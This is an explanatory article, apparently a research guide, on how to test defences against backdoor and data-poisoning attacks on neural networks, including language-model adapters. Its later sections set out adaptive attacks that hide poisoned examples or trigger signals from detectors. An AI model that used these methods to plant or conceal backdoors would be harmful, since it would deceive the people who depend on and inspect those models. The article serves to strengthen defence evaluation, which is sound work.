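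| 3. Run the defence on clean models | Overlooking false alarms and lost accuracy |
| 4. Vary the attack, data, architecture and poisoning rate | Taking success in one setting for success in general |
| 5. Tune every defence equally | Taking extra effort for a better method |
| 6. Repeat with new random seeds | Taking luck for an effect |

All six steps use existing attacks. Designing a new attack against the defence is a separate job that requires the working copy of the defence these steps produce.

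### Nine backdoors in 2020

Veldanda and Garg ran what they called the first side-by-side evaluation of the leading defences. They attributed the weakness of earlier tests to three pitfalls. Designers had tried too few attack settings, such as learning rates; assumed too much about the backdoor, for instance that the trigger is small or that every triggered input gets the same label; and not tried attacks designed to violate those assumptions.

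The test set of nine backdoored models included one with an all-to-all backdoor, one with a clean-label backdoor, and one with a trigger that needed both a yellow triangle and a red square. Two face recognisers each had three triggers (lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses), any of which worked alone.

On the seven models with a single trigger, Fine-Pruning left attack success rates ranging from 14.68% for the clean-label backdoor to 99.69% for a Post-it note, which had worked 99.82% of the time before the repair. Only the clean-label result met the 20% target. The method was also unpredictable on the face recognisers with three triggers. Sunglasses still worked 94.94% of the time when all three triggers led to the same person, but 0% of the time when each led to a different person.

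The rival defences were not tested on equal terms. Neural Cleanse was given the attacker's target label for six of the eight models on which it produced a result. That help makes its failures more convincing, such as an ASR of 99.82% for the triangle and square, but its successes are weak evidence of how it would perform without the label. Veldanda and Garg also searched for the most effective attack settings and describe no similar search for the defences. They give one figure per trigger, with no repeated runs. Their results are good evidence that these versions of the defences can be beaten, but they don't reliably show which defence is best.

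*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoning and backdoor attacks were highly sensitive to the test set-up, and proposed standard benchmarks. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) put 12 attacks and 15 defences on one software platform. BackdoorBench (Wu and colleagues) has grown to 20 attacks and 32 defences, with results for 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and conditions.

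Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 papers and also ran more than 3,000 experiments. They tested 16 defences against five attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and ImageNet-1K, using four network architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

### Reproducing the published result

A re-test should begin with the designers' code, dataset, network, attack and poisoning rate. If the result differs from the published one by more than ordinary variation between runs, the tester has to find out why before changing anything.

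A defence can fail a re-test because of a detail that seems unrelated to it. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) compares a new filter with Spectral Signatures in 24 scenarios on CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures succeeded in one scenario when the final model trained for 100 passes over the data, and in nine when it trained for 200. A critic who ran only the shorter training would have reported an almost complete failure.

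When Abad and colleagues later tested the new filter on CIFAR-100, BadNets still had an ASR of 93.8%. Their experiments leave out CIFAR-10, the dataset that defence papers use most, so a reader can't tell whether their installation of the filter would have reproduced the original success. The filter may have a real weakness, but the new dataset, unsuitable settings or a faulty installation could each explain the result.

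Some defences are re-tested only partly or not at all. Veldanda and Garg could try ABS on only one of their nine models, because its released code worked with a single dataset and network architecture. Wu and colleagues left out of their benchmark methods that were hard to reproduce because they had many settings or gave erratic results. Benchmarks therefore cover the more reproducible defences, which may also be the better ones.

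### Confirming that the attack works

The tester next trains a model on the poisoned data without any defence and measures the ASR. Without this baseline, a defence seems to work whenever the attack is broken. Abad and colleagues report these baselines, and their figures for an 18-layer ResNet show how often a standard attack fails even with no defence in place. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image, and AdvDoor's is a faint pattern computed to push any image towards the target class.

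| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 97.4% | 79.7% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 51.2% | 84.7% |
| WaNet | 56.4% | 47.9% | 49.0% |
| AdvDoor | 5.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.1% | 84.0% | 0.7% |

AdvDoor and Narcissus did not work on MNIST or ImageNet-1K. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can alter only images of the target class, which make up about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues left some of these cases out of their charts. They also note that a low detection rate on MNIST may be reasonable, since passing a model without a working backdoor is not clearly an error. Because the two attacks failed on ImageNet-1K, their findings about defences on that dataset rest on three attacks, all of which change the labels.

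A partial success should also be judged against the attack's ASR before the defence. If WaNet starts with an ASR of 49% on ImageNet-1K and a defence leaves it at 45%, the defence has removed 4 points, rather than the 55 that a starting ASR of 100% would imply. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the ASR after the defence, and according to Abad and colleagues, many papers omit the earlier figure.

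When an attack fails, the tester can often strengthen it. When Pang, Zhang and colleagues ran the BadNets attack with a mostly transparent patch of 7 by 7 pixels on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, its attack success rate (ASR) was 11.4%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With an opaque patch of only 3 by 3 pixels, the ASR was 90.0%.

A failed attack can also look stealthy, because an attack that has not planted a working backdoor may leave few traces. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, where they measured the traces that ten attacks leave in images and networks. Qi and colleagues had designed one of these, the adaptive patch attack, to evade filters. With 0.3% poisoning, it reached an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 but less than 3% on each of three other datasets.

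### Running the defence on clean models

Most models that a defender checks will probably have no backdoor, so the tester needs to run the defence on clean models too. For a detector, this gives a false-alarm rate, which matters because a detector that flags every model will find every backdoor. Qiu and colleagues found pairs of models in which Neural Cleanse flagged both the backdoored model and the clean one.

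A filter or a repair lowers a model's accuracy. Pang, Zhang and colleagues started with a clean CIFAR-10 model that was 95.4% accurate. Fine-Pruning lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, adversarial retraining by 11.1, and a method that replaces each input with a similar natural-looking image by 11.2. The last two were also the most effective of their kinds at stopping attacks, so someone who compared defences only by ASR would choose them.

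On ImageNet-1K, repairs often destroyed the model's accuracy. Abad and colleagues applied NAD, the repair based on attention maps, to models that had never had a backdoor. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is what a model scores if it gives all 1,000 classes the same label. The measured ASR was 50%, even though the models had no backdoor. These figures are consistent with models that gave every input the same label, which happened to be the attacker's in about half the runs. Another repair, i-BAU, left an ASR of 0.1%, which would look excellent on its own, but accuracy was only 1.2%.

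Testing a defence on clean data doesn't show how it will perform on poisoned data. ABL isolates suspicious examples during training and then makes the model unlearn them. It kept an accuracy of 69.7% on clean ImageNet-1K data, but accuracy fell to 0.2% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

### Varying the conditions

Published tests cover a narrow range of conditions. Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of the defences they surveyed were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. In their conclusion, they write that the 73% used *only* those two datasets, a much stronger claim that is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defences were tested on three datasets. Defences were most often tested against BadNets and the blended attack, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker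 who knows the defence, with about 55% doing so at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

Their experiments show why the narrow range matters. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, where it kept clean accuracy at roughly 65–75% on convolutional networks and left an average ASR of about 25%. Yet it destroyed models on ImageNet-1K. PDB, which plants its own protective backdoor during training, also did well on the two smaller datasets, but it did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K. That running time would matter to anyone with a large dataset, but it isn't evidence that an attacker can get past PDB.

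A defence that works on a harder dataset may still fail on an easier one. Metasift, the only method that worked on ImageNet-1K, kept about 71% accuracy there and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1%. On CIFAR-100, it cut accuracy to 12.6% even without an attack, and with 20% poisoning the ASR was still 68.3%.

Architecture also had large effects. Trap and Replace, a method that draws the backdoor into one part of the network and then replaces that part, left an ASR of about 7% on one convolutional network for CIFAR-100. It left about 51% on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

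The poisoning rate is the easiest condition to misjudge, because a higher rate does not always make the test harder. Wu and colleagues ran ABL, a defence that isolates examples the network learns unusually fast, against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. With 5% poisoning, none of the 500 examples ABL isolated was poisoned, but with 10%, all of them were, because heavier poisoning made the difference in learning speed easier to detect.

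After fine-tuning, the ASR similarly rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning leaves the network with a poorer fit to clean images, so fine-tuning on them changes the weights more. In their example, accuracy on the images used for fine-tuning was 99% with 5% poisoning and 92% with 10%.

Extra poison can weaken the attack. When Tajalli and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of the adaptive patch attack from 0.3% to 5%, its ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 30.1%. A tester can therefore make the same defence look strong or weak by choosing a different poisoning rate.

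Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. Sixteen defences, five attacks, four poisoning rates, four architectures and three datasets make 3,840 combinations. Abad and colleagues counted 2,798 successful runs, which took more than 170 days of computing. They recommend choosing conditions that differ in kind over adding more of the same. One way to do this with few runs is to start from the reproduced result and change one condition at a time, which also shows which change made the defence fail. This will miss failures that need two changes together, so it is worth adding a few runs that combine changes.

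A single score for consistency is a poor substitute for the full results. Abad and colleagues propose one that takes a defence's ASR on each dataset and averages the distances from the mean. If a defence leaves 10%, 40% and 70% on three datasets, the mean is 40% and the score is $(30 + 0 + 30)/3 = 20$. A lower score is meant to be better, but a defence that leaves 95% on every dataset scores a perfect 0, and so does one that ruins every model in the same way. Abad and colleagues noticed this problem. The three defences with scores nearest zero included i-BAU, which had ruined its ImageNet-1K models, and PDB, which had not completed the ImageNet-1K test.

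### Tuning every defence equally

Most defences have settings that strongly affect the result. When Wu and colleagues varied them, the ASR and clean accuracy of pruning methods such as ANP changed greatly. With NAD, putting too much weight on the attention maps removed much of the accuracy, and putting too little left the blended backdoor in place.

If one defence gets more tuning than another, the comparison measures tuning effort. Suppose two defences each have a 20% chance of bringing the ASR below 10% at a randomly chosen setting. A tester who tries one setting of the rival defence and ten of their own has a 20% chance of finding a setting that works for the rival, and a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of finding one that works for their own.

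Abad and colleagues avoided this by running every defence with the default settings in its released code. They argue that most papers found their settings by experiment and don't explain how to choose them for an unknown attack, so a user has only the defaults. They call this the only fair and realistic option, but acknowledge that it probably led them to underestimate several defences.

Running every defence with its default settings is less fair than it appears. Designers presumably chose those settings using the data in their own papers, so a default suits a new dataset only by luck. This may explain why Metasift did well on ImageNet-1K but badly on CIFAR-100. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of how these defences perform with default settings, but much weaker evidence against the ideas behind them, because other settings might have worked.

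The alternative is to tune every defence with the same number of trials, the same computing time and the same clean data. Abad and colleagues' guidelines allow this if each defence gets the same effort. It is hard to decide what to tune for, because a real defender can't measure the ASR of an unknown backdoor, and choosing settings by clean accuracy can give very poor results, as it did in Wu and Wang's tests of ANP. One solution is to plant known backdoors, tune on those, fix the settings, and only then test on different attacks. TrojAI enforced this kind of separation between tuning and testing with hidden test sets.

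The ordinary training that surrounds an attack needs tuning too. In horizontal federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, so an attacker can join as a participant. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, reviewed 15 papers and found that researchers often chose the honest participants' settings with little care but tuned the attackers' settings more actively.

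In the code for the A3FL attack, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant, the backdoor's accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, but main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. With better-chosen settings and no defence, they reduced how long the backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy by 98.6%, while main-task accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

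The same change improved defences that researchers had thought weak. When FoolsGold was used to defend against the Chameleon attack, the backdoor's accuracy was up to 59.9 points lower than with the usual settings. A critic who tunes only the attack may be right that the defence can fail, but will exaggerate how badly it performs in a well-run system.

### Repeating with new seeds

A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, so the same seed should give the same run. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) is a study of small add-on weights that customise a language model. In it, a single seed controls which examples are poisoned, the starting weights and the order of the training data. In a first series of runs with one seed, 10 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.7% and 25 gave 100%. Results from one seed can't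 show whether this is a sharp threshold or a gradual rise hidden by chance. A finer series with several seeds followed.

An unstable attack can also distort a comparison between defences. Suppose an attack has an ASR of 63% with one seed and 99% with another. If a tester tries one defence on the 63% model and another on the 99% model, the first may seem better by 36 points even if neither defence has any effect. Testing every defence on the same set of poisoned models removes this error.

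When training stops can matter as much as the seed. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies systems in which several organisations hold different information about the same cases. In that paper, one attack's ASR fell from 100% to 0% within two passes over the data and was back at 100% two passes later. A tester who can choose when to stop can get either result, so they have to fix the stopping rule before the run.

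Abad and colleagues repeated one of their tests ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) varied widely for more than half of the defences tested. Some of that variation may come from the attack, since 0.5% is a low poisoning rate. Measuring the ASR of each of the ten models before applying a defence would separate the attack's variation from the defence's.

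A re-test should report the mean attack success rate (ASR) together with a measure of spread. If there are only a few runs, listing every result is better still. Suppose a repair leaves ASRs of 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 89% in five runs. The mean is 20% and the median is 3%, but a buyer couldn't tell from either figure that the repair failed outright in one of the five runs.

### What a count of successes proves

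A perfect score in a small test is weaker than it sounds. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on sets of ten poisoned models, and Pang, Zhang and colleagues also trained ten models for each setting. Suppose a detector finds all ten. If its true detection rate is $p$, and the models are independent, the chance of this is $p^{10}$. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

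$$p^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

A detector that finds all ten backdoored models in a test may still miss about one in four. If it finds nine of the ten, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is about 61%. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to show a detection rate of at least 95% with the same confidence.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms and to failed attacks. A detector that flags none of ten clean models may still flag up to 26% of such models in use. If 30 randomly chosen attacks all fail against a defence, the highest success rate $q$ that is compatible with this is

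$$(1-q)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

So up to 9.5% of attacks of that kind might succeed. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

What counts as one trial depends on the claim. Running 1,000 triggered images through one repaired model measures that model's attack success rate precisely, but it is only one trial of whether the repair works on backdoored models. Ten models fine-tuned from the same backdoored original are not ten independent trials, because they may share whatever makes any one of them easy or hard to repair.

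Both bounds also assume that future cases will be random draws from the same collection as the tests, but an attacker does not draw at random. Suppose 1% of the possible combinations of trigger, poisoning rate and training settings defeat a defence. Thirty random tests have a 74% chance of missing them all. An attacker with a copy of the defence can try 300 random combinations in private, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker then uses that one every time, so the share of attacks that succeed in practice can be close to 100% rather than 1%.

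Few re-tests sample at random, even from existing attacks. Researchers mostly choose well-known attacks with usable code, and a bound computed from those attacks does not apply to a kind of trigger missing from the collection.

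## Attacking a defence with knowledge of how it works

Tests with existing attacks can't show how well a defence works against an attacker who has read the paper that introduced it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on adversarial examples, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack on the new version. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to test data, which researchers should not use for tuning.

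### From a signal to an attack

A defence that looks for backdoors has to measure some signal, such as the entropy of a model's answers. An attacker who knows the signal can check whether a backdoor can work without producing it. This is possible for all four published defences below. One of them, TeCo, is a run-time filter that corrupts each image more and more severely and checks how consistently the model responds. Mo and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the model's responses consistent.

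| Defence | Signal | A backdoor that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned examples stand apart in latent space | One that also uses correctly labelled triggered images |
| STRIP | Blended inputs give low entropy | An all-to-all backdoor |
| Neural Cleanse | One label needs an unusually small mask | One with a large trigger |
| TeCo | Responses to corrupted images are inconsistent | One trained to respond consistently |

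A backdoor can also avoid the part of the model that a defence examines. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a defence that reads certain layers of a fine-tuned model. Its designers attacked it by freezing layers 0 to 5 and training only the rest. This left the scanned layers unchanged, yet the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was unaffected. The signal had moved to other layers, where a defender might still find it.

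An attacker who controls training can make the absence of the signal part of the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda S$$

The first term is the error on clean inputs, the second is the error on triggered inputs measured against the attacker's label, and $S$ is the strength of the signal. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much error the attacker will accept in order to hide. The invented figures below are for a run-time filter.

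| $\lambda$ | ASR without the filter | Share of successful inputs that the filter catches | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 97% | 40% | 58% |
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 100 | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The backdoor is easy to detect with $\lambda = 0$ and almost gone with $\lambda = 100$. Someone who tried only those two values would report that the filter had stopped an adaptive attack, but a value in between defeats the filter more than half the time.

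When an attack fails, the tester should therefore look at each term separately. If $S$ is still high, the optimisation failed, and the result gives little information about the defence. If $S$ is low but the defence still catches the backdoor, the attacker's formula for $S$ doesn't capture what the defence measures. If $S$ falls only when the backdoor stops working, and this happens with several optimisers and many values of $\lambda$, that is some evidence that the backdoor depends on the signal.

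### Hiding poisoned examples in latent space

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both rely on a gap between the representations of clean and poisoned examples in a class. An attacker might use the distance between the two groups' averages as $S$, but this distance can be zero even when the poison is easy to find.

An invented class has eight clean images, two each at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), and two poisoned images at (0, 6) and (0, −6). Both groups average (0, 0), so the attacker's term is zero and can't be improved. But the squares of the second coordinates add up to $8 \times 9 + 2 \times 36 = 144$, while those of the first add up to only 8. Spectral Signatures therefore scores images along the second axis, where each clean image gets 9 and each poisoned one gets 36. If it deletes three images, it removes both poisoned ones.

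A better term measures whether anything can tell the two groups apart. The attacker trains a second network, a discriminator, to recognise poisoned examples from their representations, and trains the classifier to make it fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \big[L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{disc}}(\theta, \phi)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\phi$ for the discriminator's, and $L_{\text{disc}}$ for the discriminator's error. In the invented class, a discriminator could easily learn that the poisoned images have larger second coordinates, so the classifier would have to move them. If the two groups had identical representations and were equally common in the discriminator's training, the discriminator's accuracy could be no better than 50%.

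An accuracy of 50% can also mean that the discriminator is badly trained. The attacker can check by freezing the classifier and training a new discriminator from scratch. If the new one succeeds, the classifier has only learned to fool the first discriminator and has not hidden the poison. Even if the new one fails, the attacker still has to run the real filter, because it may use a different layer or different examples.

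This kind of objective can defeat detectors based on latent representations, but the attacker must control training to use it. It is therefore outside the threat model of the two 2018 filters. Qi and colleagues defeated those filters by altering only the data.

### Thirteen defences that their designers had attacked

The fullest account of how to design adaptive attacks, by Tramer and colleagues, concerns defences against adversarial examples. They report that designers tested almost none of these defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 defences from leading conferences and, using well-known techniques, greatly reduced the accuracy of every one under attack. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. They contacted all the designers, and all but one group, who didn't reply, acknowledged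 that the attacks worked.

One of the 13, The Odds are Odd, detects altered images by adding random noise to them. It assumes that noise changes a model's scores more for an altered image than for an ordinary one. Let $z(x)_y$ be the score of the label that the model predicts and $z(x)_i$ the score of another label. The detector computes

$$\bar{\Delta} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

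where $\delta$ is the noise and $\mathbb{E}_{\delta}$ the average over many draws of it. A high total means that the predicted label has lost much of its lead. In an invented case, the detector rejects anything above 3. An ordinary photograph of a dog leads by 10 points without noise and 9 with it, so it gets $-9 + 10 = 1$ and passes.

Standard attacks fail this test for two reasons. Some push the image as far as possible into the wrong class. If the wrong class leads by 30 points without noise and 12 with it, the total is 18. Others stop as soon as the label changes. If the wrong class leads by only 0.5 points, and noise puts another class ahead by 4, the total is 4.5. The designers had also tried an adaptive attack that made its images resist noise. This lowered $s_1$ but did not prevent an abnormally high $s_2$.

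Tramer and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until the model gave both images nearly the same scores, so its confidence in the altered image was also ordinary. The designers had claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught 17% of the new attacks when it used one kind of noise. With ten kinds, it caught only 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to keep the same false alarm rate. When Tramer and colleagues also averaged over the noise while matching the scores, it caught none.

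Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Small changes to an image then make the model's scores jump, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Running a standard attack for 400 steps instead of 40 did not reliably lower the loss. Tramer and colleagues plotted the loss near a few images, saw the jumps, and averaged the gradient over 20,000 nearby points at each step of their attack. This reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16% respectively.

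They recommend attacking a complicated defence by finding one or two parts whose failure would defeat the whole. One such defence was a classifier that combined three networks, four scores, random sampling and a detector. While trying a crude random attack, they discovered that its scores were noisy enough to make it misclassify 5–10% of unaltered images on each run. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same image 50 times gives a 92% chance of at least one mistake. More sampling would fix this flaw but make the classifier slower.

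These results show that a defence can fail even when its designers have tried to break it. They don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramer and colleagues selected the 13 to illustrate different ideas. The researchers also say that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness.

### What a backdoor attacker can borrow

Writing down the signal, choosing a loss that matches it and starting with the weakest part all work for backdoors too. The search itself is harder for someone who can only poison data. An attacker who alters finished images can try a change, see the result and try again on the same model. A poisoner has to choose the poisoned examples $P$ before the victim trains:

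$$\min_{P}\ \big[L_{\text{backdoor}}(w(P)) + \lambda\, S(w(P))\big]$$

Here $w(P)$ is the set of weights that the victim's training produces from data containing $P$. An exact evaluation of one choice of $P$ takes a whole training run. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All used 2 million ($100 \times 20{,}000$) gradient calculations per image. If each calculation required a training run of 1,052 seconds, which *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the attack would take about 67 years per image.

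Poisoners therefore use shortcuts, such as optimising triggers on their own model and hoping that the triggers also work on the victim's. Tramer and colleagues warn that attacks transferred between models are often weak, and that even the best usually succeed less than half the time. Their attacker has the defended model's weights, so relying on transfer makes the test too easy for the defence to pass. Poor transfer is a real obstacle for a poisoner, because the victim's model doesn't exist yet. A fair adaptive test can keep that obstacle and still optimise the poison over several models with different starting weights, much as Tramer and colleagues averaged over random noise.

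*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another on the other half, the attacker can fool it on all of them. This scoring still works for a backdoor attacker who adjusts the trigger at run time, but not for attacks that use different poisoned datasets, because the victim trains on only one of them.

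An attacker who trains a model for a customer avoids most of these difficulties, because they can test the finished model against public detectors and retrain it if one detects the backdoor. *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* studied this case. The paper notes that it is fairly easy to evade a detector with a kind of backdoor it wasn't designed to find, so it used only a small white square as the trigger, which should be easy to detect.

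The method combines "trigger specificity enhancement" with "training regulation". A specific trigger works only in its exact form, which plausibly hinders a search that finds approximate triggers. Regulating the training could keep other measurements of the model close to normal. The method evaded Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD together, although the three rely on different signals. It also evaded two newer detectors, FeatureRE and Beatrix. Using several detectors is therefore not a safe substitute for testing each against an attacker who knows about all of them.

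### Signs of a weak adaptive test

The most common warning sign that Tramer and colleagues describe is an attack borrowed from another paper. Designers often reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Such an attack may be called adaptive but have no effect on the signal the new defence relies on.

An attack that fails even with a very large budget is probably broken. In the noisy classifier's original evaluation, attacks could change every pixel of a handwritten digit by up to half its range. Changes that large can turn any image a uniform grey, leaving a classifier only able to guess the label, yet the attacks did not reduce accuracy to 0%. This check needs more care with backdoors, because extra poison can make an attack easier to detect. A failure at a 50% poisoning rate therefore does not by itself show that the search for an attack went wrong.

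A tester should also be suspicious if more steps or more restarts would still improve the attack, or if a paper gives only the final detection rate. Without the value of the signal before and after the attack, a reader can't tell whether the attacker hid anything. For poisoning attacks, the most important figure is the ASR of a new model trained on the poisoned data without the defence.

### How defence papers attack their own methods

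*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, from August 2026, lacks that last figure. Its defence, Trapping and Removing (TR), adds a small branch alongside the main network during training. Simple triggers are quick to learn, so the small branch tends to learn them first, and extra loss terms keep them out of the main network. After training, the defender discards the branch.

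TR's designers built three adaptive attacks against it. In each, the attacker optimised a faint trigger for every poisoned image while training their own model, then released the images for the victim to train on with TR.

| Attacker's aim | Attacker's model: clean accuracy | Attacker's model: ASR | Victim's model with TR: clean accuracy | Victim's model with TR: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the poison slow to learn | 88.23% | 99.99% | 94.49% | 0% |
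| Keep the poison out of the small branch | 81.04% | 99.84% | 94.16% | 0.01% |
| Make poisoned images resemble clean ones | 75.58% | 80.84% | 90.03% | 1.90% |

The drop in ASR from 99.99% to 0% can't be confidently attributed to TR, because the victim also trained a new model from different starting weights. The designers put the result down to triggers that transfer poorly to another training run. If so, the backdoor might have failed on a new model with no defence at all. The ASR of a new model trained without TR would show how much of the drop TR caused, but the paper reports no such control for these attacks.

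The clean accuracy supports this concern. Elsewhere in the paper, an undefended network of the same design reached about 94% under ordinary attacks after 200 passes over the data. The 88.23% comes from a model that the attacker trained for only ten passes while optimising the triggers, so a victim training without TR would not have ended up with that accuracy.

The second attack also failed in its aim of keeping the poison out of the small branch. It partly succeeded on the attacker's model, where the branch had an ASR of 55.59%, compared with 99.84% for the main network. But during the victim's training, the branch learned the backdoor anyway. The signal TR relies on was therefore still present, so the test doesn't show how TR would perform without it.

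The three results show that this way of making triggers does not defeat TR on CIFAR-10. That is useful to know because a real poisoner would also have to cope with a new training run. But they are weak evidence about poisoners who optimise over several models or use triggers known to transfer.

The paper's own experiments suggest a better target for an attack, because they show that TR can fail when its small branch is a different size. For one network, the branch has two blocks of layers, and WaNet, the image-warping attack, had an ASR of 1.33%. With one block the ASR was 81.71%, and with three it was 80.41%. A second existing attack, whose trigger varies from image to image, had an ASR of 1.06% with two blocks, 86.34% with one and 65.16% with three. An attacker can't change the size of the branch but can predict it from the network's design, then look for triggers that are too complex for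 the branch to learn early. Testing each trigger would take one training run, with no optimisation through the defence.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a better baseline for its adaptive tests. Its defence, CGD, uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text. CGD flags training images whose labels conflict with CLIP's predictions, which catches most mislabelled poison. To catch clean-label poison, it also flags images that a model trained on the suspect data fits unusually well after five passes. It then retrains the model to unlearn the flagged images.

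Without CGD, the five adaptive attacks had success rates from 77.7% to 100%, on models with clean accuracies of at least 91.5%. With CGD, the highest success rate was 2.4%. The attacks evidently worked on normally trained models, so their failure here can be attributed to the defence.

The attacks were less convincing. Three weakened a known clean-label trigger by masking random pieces of it, making it more transparent, or both. This made the trigger harder to learn, but the attacks did not optimise against CGD's score. The other two mixed features of two classes in one image and labelled it as a third class. Xu and colleagues explain that CLIP may confuse the two classes in the picture but still identifies the third as a mismatch. This explains why CGD succeeded, but it also means these two attacks never removed the signal they were supposed to hide.

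Xu and colleagues tested CGD on 17 datasets and found a weakness on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where an existing attack called BPP still had an ASR of 100% after the defence. CLIP's accuracy on SVHN was 13.4%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. They had already simulated a weaker CLIP by adding noise to its outputs, and CGD still worked when CLIP's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was down to 7.5%. But guessing among Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes would give 0.5%, so the noisy CLIP was still 15 times as accurate as chance. An attacker who knew how CGD works would look for victims whose images CLIP can't recognise.

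*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* goes further than either paper. Its designers froze the layers that the defence reads, then tried to hide the freezing, fake the evidence of normal training, train at a different scale, and optimise directly against the defence's formula. The last two attacks defeated the defence, and the paper reports them as fully as the ones that failed. This tells a user more than a table in which every attack fails, because it shows roughly how much effort the defence can withstand. Abad and colleagues recorded, among other things, whether each defence paper tested an adaptive attacker, but that measure would not distinguish these three papers.

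### When to stop

A tester who breaks a defence can stop at once, but one who keeps failing needs a better reason to stop than running out of ideas.

One defensible rule is to stop attacking a defence only after the same attack has beaten a simplified version of it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) applies this rule to adversarial examples by modifying the defended classifier so that every test image is certain to have at least one successful alteration nearby. An attack passes if it finds one at least 95% of the time. The original attack on one published defence found one only 4% of the time, so its failure against the real defence was very weak evidence that the defence worked. After the researchers corrected how the attack handled some layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, it found one every time.

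Passing this test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, since some poor attacks passed. A break of the real defence is still valid if the attack failed the test, as some successful attacks did.

A similar test for backdoors would need a filter with a deliberate weakness. A tester could choose a pattern, check that it works as a trigger, and make the filter score an image as less suspicious the more of the pattern it contains. This would guarantee that a successful attack exists. If an adaptive attack that searches for triggers finds neither this pattern nor another that works as well, the search is too weak for its failure against the unmodified filter to count as evidence that the filter holds. Removing one component from a defence is easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a successful attack exists.

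A second rule is to fix a budget in advance and report it. The budget should cover training runs, computing time, the settings tried and the steps in each search. TR takes 1,332 seconds per run on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card, so 100 runs would take about 37 hours. A designer with the computing resources to run a conference paper's experiments can usually manage that. For a large language model, 100 training runs may be impractical, and the claim should then be limited to attackers with a similar budget. If the ASR was still rising when the budget ran out, the tester has not found the limit of the attack.

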